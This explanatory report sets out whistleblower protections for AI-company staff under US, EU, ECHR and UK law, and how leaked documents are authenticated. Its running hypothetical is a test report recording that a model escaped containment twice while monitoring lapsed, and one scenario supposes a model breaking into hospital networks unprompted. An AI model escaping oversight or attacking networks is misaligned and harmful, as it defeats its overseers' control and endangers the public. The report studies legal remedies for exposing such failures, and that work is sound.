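Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects every employee and covers reports to a wider range of public bodies, but only reports of suspected violations of law. It also bars employers from punishing an employee because they think she may report to an agency. But it does not protect employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company could argue that this exception covers a report full of technical detail, even one sent to the authorities. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so it is the safer basis for a claim by an employee who qualifies under both.

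The Institute for Law & AI calls the $10,000 penalty meagre. It is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer making $500 million a year, the level at which SB 53's extra duties begin. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to the developer, because a researcher who loses a large salary and unvested shares could claim far more than $10,000 in damages. However, she may have to pay her own living costs for years before a court awards anything.

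New York's section 740 would suit a safety researcher better in some ways. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without a 50-casualty threshold, and since 2022 it has covered individual contractors. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, for example if the danger is imminent and serious or if she reasonably expects the supervisor to destroy evidence. A researcher in a developer's New York office could therefore report some dangers to the state that her Californian colleague could not. These laws would not protect either researcher for going to a newspaper.

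### Leaks to the press and securities law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The act covers publicly traded companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and now Anthropic. A company might commit fraud by telling investors that it closely monitors its tests when it does not, though having an unsafe model is not fraud in itself.

*Tides v. Boeing* (2011) settled whether the Act protects leaks to the press, at least in California and the other western states that share a federal appeals court. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited the controls on Boeing's computer systems and thought the company was handling the work improperly. They spoke to a reporter at the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, which published a story about Boeing's computer security. Boeing fired both men for giving information to the media without permission.

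The Act protects people who "cause information to be provided" to federal agencies or Congress, and the auditors argued that a newspaper story might do that because officials read newspapers. The court rejected this argument because Congress had named three groups of recipients, and the list would have little purpose if an employee could reach them by telling the public. The court contrasted the Act with the law for federal employees, in which Congress had protected disclosures without such a list.

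The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay, but to a narrower group. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, had told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, but he had not told the SEC when the company dismissed him. An employee who takes evidence of fraud to a newspaper or to her own managers, but not to the SEC, has no claim under the Act.

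Dodd-Frank is still relevant to privately held AI companies, because they can also defraud investors. An SEC rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. The rule does not cover conversations with reporters.

### Talking publicly about working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private employees, whether or not they have a union, the right to act together over pay and conditions. It has no list of protected recipients, and employees may take their case to the public. In *DirecTV v. NLRB* (2016), an employer had fired satellite television installers after they told a local news programme in Florida that a new pay policy pushed them to mislead customers. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, and a federal appeals court upheld the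 ruling.

The protection has two limits that matter for AI safety. Employees can lose it by attacking their employer's product without connecting the attack to a labour dispute. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that mocked their station's programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. The complaint must also concern the employees' own working conditions. In 2004 the Board refused to protect nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were complaining on behalf of the residents.

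The engineer and her colleagues would have a reasonable claim to protection if they told a reporter that they were too short-staffed to watch tests overnight. She probably would not have one if she told the reporter that the model might attack a hospital, because that is a danger to the public rather than a working condition. A researcher who supervises others may have no rights under the Act.

California has a similar rule in section 232.5 of its Labor Code, which forbids employers from punishing staff for disclosing information about working conditions. It doesn't limit who may receive the information, but it excludes trade secrets and proprietary material. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), a state appeals court allowed Google employees to pursue claims that the company's confidentiality rules broke this law and several others. These laws protect some of what employees say publicly about their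 jobs, but they would rarely protect the disclosure of an internal test report.

### Federal employees and contractors

In July 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned federal air marshals of a possible plot to hijack passenger planes. Days later it cancelled their overnight missions from Las Vegas to save on hotel costs. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, objected to a supervisor and contacted the inspector general's office. When that failed, he told a reporter at MSNBC. Members of Congress criticised the cuts and the TSA reversed them. The TSA fired MacLean in 2006 after learning he was the source.

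The Whistleblower Protection Act lets federal employees tell anyone, including the press, about what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public safety, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned to cut air marshals from some flights. A TSA regulation prohibited disclosing such information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that a regulation did not count as a "law" under the Act's exception, and that the statute behind the regulation did not itself prohibit his disclosure. The Court did not decide whether he had reasonably believed that the cuts were dangerous.

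A federal employee who tests AI models might therefore be able to warn a newspaper about one, while the developer's own engineer could not safely do so. But the federal employee would have to leave out the developer's trade secrets. A separate criminal statute forbids officials to reveal them without authority and would probably count as a law that specifically prohibits the disclosure.

Some private employees already have part of this protection. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) describes two federal statutes that cover employees of government contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. These employees may report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to members of Congress, among others, but the statutes don't protect reports to journalists.

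These statutes could matter at a company such as OpenAI, which sells to the federal government, though a court might ask how closely the danger was connected to the government's work. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, private-sector protections generally cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, not AI safety warnings. The contractor statutes are an important exception.

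On 20 November 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about any request from Congress concerning their work with the executive branch. The order does not change the whistleblower statutes. National Law Review points out that it does not mention employees, so a manager who learns that an engineer has spoken to a congressional committee may not know how to respond. Punishing the engineer for it could break the law, even if the manager was trying to obey the order.

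### Breach of contract and trade secrets

An employer can also sue the person who made a disclosure, whether or not it dismisses her. The simplest claim is for breach of the confidentiality agreement. The company can ask a court to order her to return the document and stop sharing it, and to award money for losses the company can prove. Those losses are often hard to prove, because customers who leave after a newspaper story may be reacting to the danger itself. Defending the case would still cost her a great deal. Courts are much less willing to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reports to the authorities, and section 1107.1 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent the reports it protects.

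Trade-secret law applies regardless of the contract's terms. A *trade secret* is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue someone who discloses a secret in breach of a duty of confidence. A court can double the damages if the person acted wilfully and maliciously. California has its own version of the law.

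Any details of the model's design in the engineer's test report could easily qualify as trade secrets. The fact that nobody was running the monitoring is harder to call a trade secret, because a competitor would gain little from knowing it.

Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. This would be hard to prove against an engineer who only wanted to warn the public, but much easier if she had sent the design to a rival that was about to hire her.

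Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code gives whistleblowers immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. It protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She can also disclose the secret in a court document filed under seal, which keeps it from the public. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. An employer cannot claim doubled damages or legal fees from a worker if it left notice of the immunity out of their confidentiality agreement.

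The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press. It also requires a suspected violation of law, whereas SB 53 protects reports of some dangers that are legal. If the monitoring had broken no promise in the framework, section 1107.1 might bar the company from punishing the engineer for telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but the federal immunity might not cover any trade secrets she included.

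### When employees take documents

A whistleblower usually needs documents to be believed, but a law that protects a report does not always protect copying the files that support it. American courts have generally looked at how the employee got the documents, how many she took, whether they were relevant and who received them. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court added two factors, the scope of the employer's confidentiality policy and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

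Employees who search through other people's files tend to lose in court. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter* (1996), a man who believed he had lost a promotion because of his age went through his supervisor's desk and copied papers he found there. The court held that discrimination law did not protect the search, even if he was right about the promotion.

Employees who take more company data than they need to support their claims also risk liability. Mary Cafasso suspected her employer, a division of General Dynamics, of defrauding the government. She copied almost 11 gigabytes of company data, much of it irrelevant to her suspicions. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held her liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The court left open whether public policy might excuse someone who took only what she reasonably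 needed to bring her claim.

A person who gives documents only to a lawyer may still have to defend that decision in court. Timothy Loftus, a manager at the insurer Unum, took files and gave them to his lawyer, saying he wanted to expose unlawful practices. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim against him at an early stage because it did not yet know what he had taken or whether he planned to use it for anything else. It also ordered him to hand over the documents.

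### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, would create the first federal protection written for people who work on AI. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
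- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about foreign spies would have fitted the last of these well.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from federal whistleblower law, so courts have already interpreted it. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe, and her agency later fired her. The appeals court that hears such cases considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. In 2010 it ruled that at least some of her statements met the standard, though they described car accidents and thinly staffed patrols rather than a catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this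 approach to the threshold in SB 53.

By that test, the engineer's report is promising evidence because it records two recent escapes and a specific lapse in monitoring. A general warning that advanced AI might one day kill everyone would meet the test less easily, because it describes an enormous harm but not how or when it would happen.

The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues who can act on the problem, but not to journalists or external evaluators. A person who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration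 first.

The bill protects only a "lawful act". If an engineer copied confidential files to make her report, her employer would probably argue that the copying was unlawful and that the bill did not protect her. The bill does not widen the federal trade-secret immunity or make ignoring a danger illegal. If a company ignored a danger without breaking any law, an employee who reported it might therefore be protected against dismissal but still face a trade-secret claim.

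*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

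In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This quicker procedure avoids a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work before election campaigning* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked a series of other bills by objecting during the last week before the election break. The whistleblower bill did not pass either and was still pending on 5 November.

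Congress had not finished the defence bill by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export limits to the final text but does not mention whistleblowers. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress convenes, will lapse. The whistleblower bill's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Three of its six original Senate sponsors were Democrats, so the change of control need not end its chances.

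### One test report, four recipients

The engineer is best protected if she sends the report to California's Attorney General. She has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its own framework, so section 1107.1 forbids retaliation. The company cannot use her confidentiality agreement to stop her. The trade-secret immunity applies as long as she sends the report in confidence and only to report the suspected violation. Her position would be weaker if she attached unrelated model designs.

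Giving the report to a lawyer is nearly as safe. The same immunity applies if she wants advice on reporting the violation, and her conversations with the lawyer are normally confidential. Section 1107.1 does not list lawyers as protected recipients, but she could sue under section 1102.5 if the company dismissed her because it thought she was preparing to contact the authorities about a broken law. If she used the lawyer to pass the report to a newspaper, she would probably lose the immunity, because she would no longer be sharing it solely to report or investigate a violation.

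If she discloses to an external evaluator, the result depends mainly on whether her employer has authorised the disclosure. If it has not, the company could dismiss her and sue, though it might have trouble proving much loss if the evaluator kept the report confidential. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures made "indirectly" to an official, so she could argue that she meant the evaluator to forward the report to the Attorney General, but relying on this argument would be a considerable risk because little case law supports it.

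The newspaper is the riskiest recipient for her, though it would face much less legal risk itself. The California, New York and securities laws would not protect her, and labour law probably would not either. She could lose her job and be sued for breach of contract and, if the report reveals valuable technical secrets, for trade-secret misappropriation. She is unlikely to be prosecuted unless she meant someone to profit from the secrets.

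An employee who reports to the Attorney General before leaking to a newspaper keeps her protection for the official report, but the company can still dismiss her over the leak if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so even if she had not made the report. A published copy of a confidential document, traced to her, would be strong evidence of that.

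## European and British law: when going public is protected

European law can protect an employee who gives evidence to a newspaper, while most American laws covering AI companies' staff do not. This protection has conditions, and an employee who misjudges them may lose it.

The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It covers people who learn through their work of a breach of EU law in certain fields and have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. A breach can include conduct that is technically lawful but defeats a law's purpose. Contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff qualify. External evaluators, whom California's SB 53 leaves out, very probably would too. A stranger who finds a company's exposed files would not qualify, because the Directive is meant to protect people whose work makes them vulnerable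 to retaliation.

A directive binds governments, and each member state has to write it into its own law. An employee generally can't enforce it directly against a private employer, so her case depends on how well her country has done this.

### The conditions in Article 15

Article 15 of the Directive protects a public disclosure if the person meets any one of three conditions.

She can publish if she has reported to a competent authority and it took no appropriate action in time. She may go to the authority directly or report inside the company first, but an internal report alone is not enough. Article 15 requires that she "first reported internally and externally, or directly externally". Koivula and Koch state the rule more loosely, writing that the person must have reported "internally or externally", and the Government Accountability Project's *Raising the Floor*, a 2026 study of the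 27 national laws, also describes a choice between the two. An engineer who relied on either might wait three months for her manager to act and then call a reporter without having met this condition.

Under the Directive's preamble, whether the authority acted appropriately depends on objective criteria tied to its duties to assess the allegation and end any breach, not on whether the whistleblower is satisfied. An authority that looks into a report and reasonably concludes that the breach was clearly minor may have done enough.

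She can also publish without reporting to anyone if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The Directive's examples are an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage, which the preamble says includes physical harm to a person. A manifest danger is an obvious one, and it need not be imminent. She doesn't have to prove the danger, and the Directive, unlike SB 53, sets no minimum number of casualties.

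Under the remaining condition, she can go straight to the public if she reasonably believes that reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. Evidence might be destroyed, for example, or officials might be colluding with the company.

Article 15 allows for national systems that protect people who talk to the press. Sweden's is the best known, though it mainly protects public employees.

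### How the Directive came to cover the AI Act

The Directive has covered reports of infringements of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, when Article 87 of the Act took effect. Before then, an employee at an AI company had to fit her concern into a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection.

The change matters most at companies whose general-purpose models the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires these companies to assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. An employee who finds that a model's weights are poorly protected can now point to a specific legal duty. Her disclosure must still concern a breach of the law, or at least conduct that defeats the law's purpose. Even a large danger does not qualify if no EU law addresses it.

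Koivula and Koch (2025) thought it was unclear whether risks from *internal deployment*, a company's own use of a model, would qualify. The AI Act mostly regulates models that reach the market. It exempts research and testing before that point, and its preamble also exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But the preamble also says companies should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, which would include the time before release. An engineer who sees poor monitoring of an unreleased model therefore can't be sure that it is a breach. This gap is serious because some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 began inside companies' own test environments.

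National law is another source of doubt. The Directive's list of covered laws does not include the AI Act, so a country that copied that list may not have mentioned the Act in its statute. A court might still protect an employee by relying on Article 87, but the employee would be taking a risk by counting on that.

People who report to EU bodies, such as the AI Office, which has an online reporting tool, receive the same protection as those who report to national authorities. But Article 15 refers to the response period for national authorities, and does not expressly say that a person may publish if the AI Office fails to respond. Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which can pass the case on.

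### A report made on 7 September 2026

Suppose the engineer who worries about test monitoring works in an EU country whose law follows the Directive exactly and covers the AI Act. The model is on sale there, and she has reasonable grounds to believe that her company is breaking Article 55. She reports directly to the competent national authority, which receives her report on Monday 7 September.

The authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give her feedback within three months. Article 11 does not specify when the three months start. Under Article 9, the three months for internal reports run from the acknowledgement, so it is safer to assume the same here.

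| Stage | Counting from receipt | Counting from an acknowledgement on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period ends | 7 December 2026 | 14 December 2026 |
| Extended period ends | 7 March 2027 | 14 March 2027 |

If she hears nothing, she could probably publish from 15 December. However, the authority can take six months in "duly justified cases", and the preamble gives the nature and complexity of the subject as reasons. An investigation of an advanced AI model could easily meet that description. If the authority has properly extended the period, she would have to wait until the middle of March to publish under this condition. The Directive does not expressly require the authority to tell her about an extension, so she should ask in writing before she goes to a reporter.

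The authority's reply can also affect whether the law protects her if she goes public. If it writes on 1 December that it has opened an investigation and asked for the test logs, it has probably taken appropriate action, even though the model is still on sale. If it writes only that her report is "under review", that would be much weaker evidence of action.

Some facts would let her publish in September without waiting:

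- The company is about to release the model's weights to the public, and its tests show that the model breaks into hospital networks without being told to. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so the damage could be irreversible.
- A manager has told staff to delete the test logs that night, and the authority is unlikely to secure them in time.
- The official who handles AI reports gave an earlier reporter's name to the company.

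A general belief that future models will be dangerous would not be enough. Fear of her manager is a reason to go to the authority instead of reporting internally, but it does not by itself allow her to go to the press. Fear that the company will dismiss her for contacting the authority is harder to judge, because Article 15 does not specify how large "a risk of retaliation" must be. Nearly every employee faces some risk, so a court would probably want specific facts, such as a threat or the company's treatment of a colleague.

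### Liability, trade secrets and documents obtained through a crime

If the engineer meets the Directive's conditions, Article 21 protects her from dismissal. It also prevents the company from holding her liable for defamation, copyright infringement, disclosing trade secrets or violating a confidentiality agreement, as long as she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Article 24 prevents her from signing these rights away.

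The necessity requirement limits what she can hand over. A log showing that the model escaped is probably necessary to reveal poor monitoring, but the design of its neural network probably isn't. The preamble excludes "superfluous information" from protection, which would be a problem for anyone who passed on a large, unsorted collection like the Tesla Files, a 2023 leak that mixed safety complaints with employees' personal data.

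In court, a whistleblower has to show that she made a protected disclosure and suffered harm, such as dismissal. EU law then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds for its action. This test is easier for her to meet than the one in SB 53, which would require her to first prove a link between the disclosure and the harm. But national laws often weaken the EU rule. The Government Accountability Project gave 14 of the 27 member states no credit for their versions of it.

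Article 21 also covers how a whistleblower obtained the evidence. The preamble protects people who copy documents against company rules, read a colleague's emails or open files they do not normally use. American courts have generally been much less forgiving of such searches. If obtaining the information was itself a crime, national criminal law still applies, but the preamble preserves the person's protection against claims over the disclosure. An employee who hacked a server could therefore go to prison for the intrusion but still have a defence if the company sued her for publishing what she found.

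Protection for going public depends heavily on what each country treats as a crime. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), gave sixteen of its documents to a journalist. In 2016, a court in Luxembourg convicted him of offences including theft from his employer and fraudulent access to a computer system.

### Freedom of expression: Guja and Halet

Halet took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. This court is separate from the EU and hears complaints against 46 countries, including the UK and every EU member state. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression.

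The court had set out its approach in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press office of Moldova's chief prosecutor. He gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that a senior politician had put pressure on prosecutors in a case against police officers, and he lost his job. The court found that his dismissal had violated Article 10. Yurttaguel (2024) lists the six criteria it used to weigh the public's interest in the information against an employee's duty of loyalty:

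1. the channel the person used to report;
2. the public interest in the information;
3. whether the information was authentic;
4. whether the person acted in good faith;
5. the damage to the employer;
6. the severity of the punishment.

Guja was a public employee, but the court has also applied these principles to dismissals under ordinary employment law. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), it found a violation after German courts upheld the dismissal of a nurse who had filed a criminal complaint about poor care at a home for elderly people.

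Halet's case tested how the criteria apply when the employer has broken no law. PwC had obtained highly favourable tax agreements for multinational companies in Luxembourg. A colleague had already leaked many of them, and a French television programme had reported on them in 2012. Halet then contacted the programme's journalist and gave him fourteen tax returns and two covering letters. He received a suspended prison sentence and a fine, which an appeal court later reduced to a €1,000 fine alone. In 2021, a smaller panel of the human rights court ruled against him. The decision alarmed experts on whistleblowing and press freedom, according to Voorhoof (2023) in *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg*.

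The court's Grand Chamber reversed that result by twelve votes to five in February 2023. The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) kept the six criteria but changed how courts should apply several of them:

- **Channel:** Going straight to the media was acceptable because the employer had done nothing illegal that Halet could have reported.
- **Public interest:** Information can deserve protection when it reveals lawful but reprehensible conduct, or adds to an existing debate on a controversial matter. It does not have to be entirely new.
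- **Damage:** Courts must consider harm to others, such as the employer's clients, as well as to the employer. The Luxembourg courts had counted only the harm to PwC. The Grand Chamber counted the theft of data, the breach of professional secrecy and the harm to clients, and still found that the public interest outweighed them.
- **Punishment:** Even a €1,000 fine was disproportionate, because a criminal conviction can discourage other people from speaking.

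The ruling could help someone who discloses a serious AI danger that breaks no law, which the Directive might not cover. But Halet's documents concerned tax, and a court considering the publication of an unpatched security flaw would have to weigh the harm attackers could do with it.

Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argued that the judgment still fell short. The court weighs each case on its own facts and declined to define a whistleblower in general terms, so an employee can't know the outcome in advance. The process is also slow. Halet contacted the journalist in May 2012 and won almost eleven years later. An employee must normally go through the national courts first, and the complaint is then against the state for failing to protect them, not against the company that dismissed them.

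### The United Kingdom

The Directive does not apply in the UK. In England, Wales and Scotland, the main protection is in the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, and Northern Ireland has a similar law. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a particular kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal or threaten more than one person. UK law is therefore broader than the Directive for AI risks that regulators have not yet addressed.

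Sections 43G and 43H of the Employment Rights Act 1996 can protect disclosures to the press. Both require the worker to reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not to act for personal gain, and to act reasonably in all the circumstances. A worker who sells a story to a newspaper would usually lose the protection.

Section 43G also requires one of the following:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports to it or to a *prescribed person*, an official body that the government has named to receive reports on certain subjects.
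- No prescribed person covers the failure, and she reasonably believes that evidence would probably be hidden or destroyed if she told her employer.
- She has already disclosed substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.

An employment tribunal deciding whether a worker acted reasonably considers who received the information, how serious the failure was, and whether it was continuing or likely to recur. It also considers whether her disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that her employer owed to someone else. If she had already reported the matter, the tribunal looks at what the employer or official body did, or could reasonably have done, in response. If she had reported it internally, the tribunal also considers whether she followed company procedure.

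An internal report can therefore be enough in Britain, but not under the Directive's equivalent condition. The two OpenAI employees whose executives told them testing had to move quickly would have met the third condition if they had worked in London. They would still have had to show that going to a newspaper was reasonable. British law sets no fixed waiting period, which helps someone facing an urgent danger but makes it harder for her to know when she has waited long enough.

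Section 43H covers failures of an "exceptionally serious nature" and requires no earlier report. A model's proven ability to help someone make a biological weapon would be a strong candidate for this category, but a chatbot that sometimes gave poor advice probably wouldn't qualify. The tribunal decides whether the failure was serious enough, so a worker can be unprotected under this section even if she reasonably believed it was. The tribunal must also pay particular attention to who received the information.

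The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which introduced these sections, required the worker to act in good faith. Parliament later relaxed this requirement. Since June 2013, a bad motive no longer defeats the claim, though a tribunal can reduce compensation by up to a quarter because of it.

British law protects workers much less in how they obtain evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher who believed that his school's new computer system was insecure broke into it to prove it, then told the headmaster. The Court of Appeal held that the school could discipline him for the break-in, because the law protected his disclosure but not his investigation. An engineer who tested her company's security without permission could lose her case for the same reason, even if she was right about the flaw.

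### Whether the conditions are too strict

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), an association of public broadcasters, called for stronger protection under the Directive for people who disclose directly to the media. In its response to a European Commission consultation on 24 April 2026, it objected to requirements to exhaust internal reporting channels or prove imminent public danger, and said the resulting uncertainty discourages sources.

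Article 15 is less strict than this description. A source doesn't have to use an internal channel first, and needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a danger exists. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because a source has to predict how a court will interpret "manifest danger" before she speaks. The EBU also points out that protection varies between countries. Its members have an interest in the outcome because they depend on sources, but the uncertainty is evident from the Directive itself.

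Other critics think the larger problem is how countries have implemented the Directive. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers*, published in April 2026, finds that no member state protects whistleblowers adequately. The anti-corruption group warns that reopening the Directive could weaken existing rights, and wants governments to fix and enforce their own laws instead. Its full report, *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), identifies gaps in remedies and the burden of proof, and poorly funded enforcement.

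The Government Accountability Project's scores support both criticisms. National laws scored 87% for compliance with the Directive's own rules on public disclosure, counting partial compliance as half. They scored only 28% on a broader standard that requires laws to let people choose their audience without loopholes. Most countries have therefore copied Article 15 fairly well, which suggests that better implementation alone would not give the EBU what it wants. But an employee who meets every condition may still struggle to get her job back, since 15 of the 27 countries received no credit for reinstating people in their former position.

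There is also a good case for going to the authorities first. According to the preamble, information should quickly reach people who can investigate a problem and have the power to fix it. Authorities must keep a reporter's identity confidential, and they may not use or disclose trade secrets beyond what the follow-up requires. They can also protect people who are wrongly accused. In AI cases, the European Commission, unlike a newspaper, can demand documents from a company and evaluate its model.

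These advantages depend on an authority that is independent and acts in time. According to the Government Accountability Project, only nine countries clearly guarantee the independence of those who run reporting channels. It warns that when a channel is badly run, wrongdoers can learn of a report in time to discredit the person who made it. The Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026) also notes concern over a German court ruling that limits protection for reports to authorities.

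The Commission's review could reduce the uncertainty while keeping the preference for reporting to authorities. If the Directive required an authority to announce and justify any extension before the first three months ended, the engineer would know in December whether she had to wait until March.

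## How far leaked evidence can be trusted

Whether an engineer can legally publish a test report has little bearing on what the report proves. *Authentication* means showing that a document is what its supplier claims it is, but an authentic document can still contain false information.

The engineer's report records that a model escaped twice while nobody was monitoring it. Its readers have five things to find out:

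- **Is it authentic?** Someone at the company must have written it, and nobody must have altered it since.
- **Is it complete?** A missing appendix might explain that staff had loosened the model's restrictions on purpose, to see what it would do.
- **Is it current?** The company may have restored the monitoring the following week.
- **Could the source know this?** She may have read the logs herself or heard about the escapes from a colleague.
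- **Does it support the safety claim?** Two escapes show that containment failed in that test, which is not the same as showing that the product on sale is dangerous.

### Checking a document

A computer file usually carries *metadata*, such as the date someone created it and the account they used. A reporter has good reason to doubt a source's story if the metadata contradicts it. Metadata that matches the story is weaker evidence, because anyone can edit it with free software. Missing metadata shows very little, since careful sources remove it to protect themselves.

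Digital signatures are hard to fake. Many companies' mail servers sign every outgoing email under a standard called DKIM. The server calculates the signature from the message and a secret key, and the company publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check it. Changing one word of the signed text makes the check fail. A valid signature on a leaked OpenAI email would show that OpenAI's server had sent that text, but not who wrote the email or whether its claims were true. Screenshots, PDFs and chat messages usually have no such signature.

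Experts can notice what software misses, which is why the German newspaper Handelsblatt had outside specialists examine the Tesla Files before publishing. They are less helpful for assessing a secret model design, because most people who understand it work for the company or its competitors. They can also reject a genuine document because it seems too outrageous. Some readers might have dismissed Meta's chatbot rules for that reason if Meta had not confirmed them.

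A company's confirmation is usually the best evidence that a leaked document is authentic, because the company has the original and has little reason to claim a damaging forgery as its own. But the company may decline to comment, and it can confirm a document while disputing what it means.

### The fabricated food-delivery whistleblower

In January 2026, a hoax post on Reddit accused an unnamed food delivery company of giving its drivers a "desperation score". The poster claimed to be a software engineer and said the company hid well-paid orders from the most desperate drivers because they would accept worse ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, condemned the alleged practices before a journalist exposed the hoax, according to Fortune (2026).

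That journalist, Casey Newton, tells the story in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. When Newton asked for proof, the user sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper marked "Confidential". The paper was full of charts and formulas and described the system behind the score. Newton admits it fooled him at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see it was nonsense.

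Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in images its AI produces, and its Gemini chatbot can detect the watermark. When Newton uploaded the badge, Gemini reported that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. Newton then asked the man for his name and LinkedIn profile, and the man ended the conversation. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company read the paper and pointed out mistakes. He explained that companies describe their experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not write down plans to exploit people and evade regulators. The paper was also suspiciously convenient, because it supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including some that had nothing to do with the score.

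Each of these signs could have misled Newton if he had relied on it alone. A fake badge made with another company's software might carry no SynthID watermark, and a real badge might carry one if its owner had used a Google tool to blur his name. Genuine whistleblowers often refuse to identify themselves. The Verge tested the post's text and judged it "most likely AI-generated", according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. But detection tools make mistakes, and an insider might use a chatbot to disguise his writing style.

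Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the post was about them. DoorDash's Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean called what it described "antithetical to how DoorDash operates", according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026). A company that did use such a score would probably have denied it too, so the fake badge and paper are stronger evidence of a hoax than the denials. But they discredit only this post, and don't rule out that some delivery company ranks its drivers this way.

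Newton writes that he would once have found such a document highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. AI tools can now produce one in minutes. Someone could fake an AI safety evaluation the same way, using developers' published test reports as a template.

A forger can also mix fakes with real documents. According to Platformer, Russian military intelligence did this in 2017, when it leaked real and phony emails connected with Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign. Confirming that a few emails in such a batch were genuine would not show that the rest were.

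### OpenAI's Q* project

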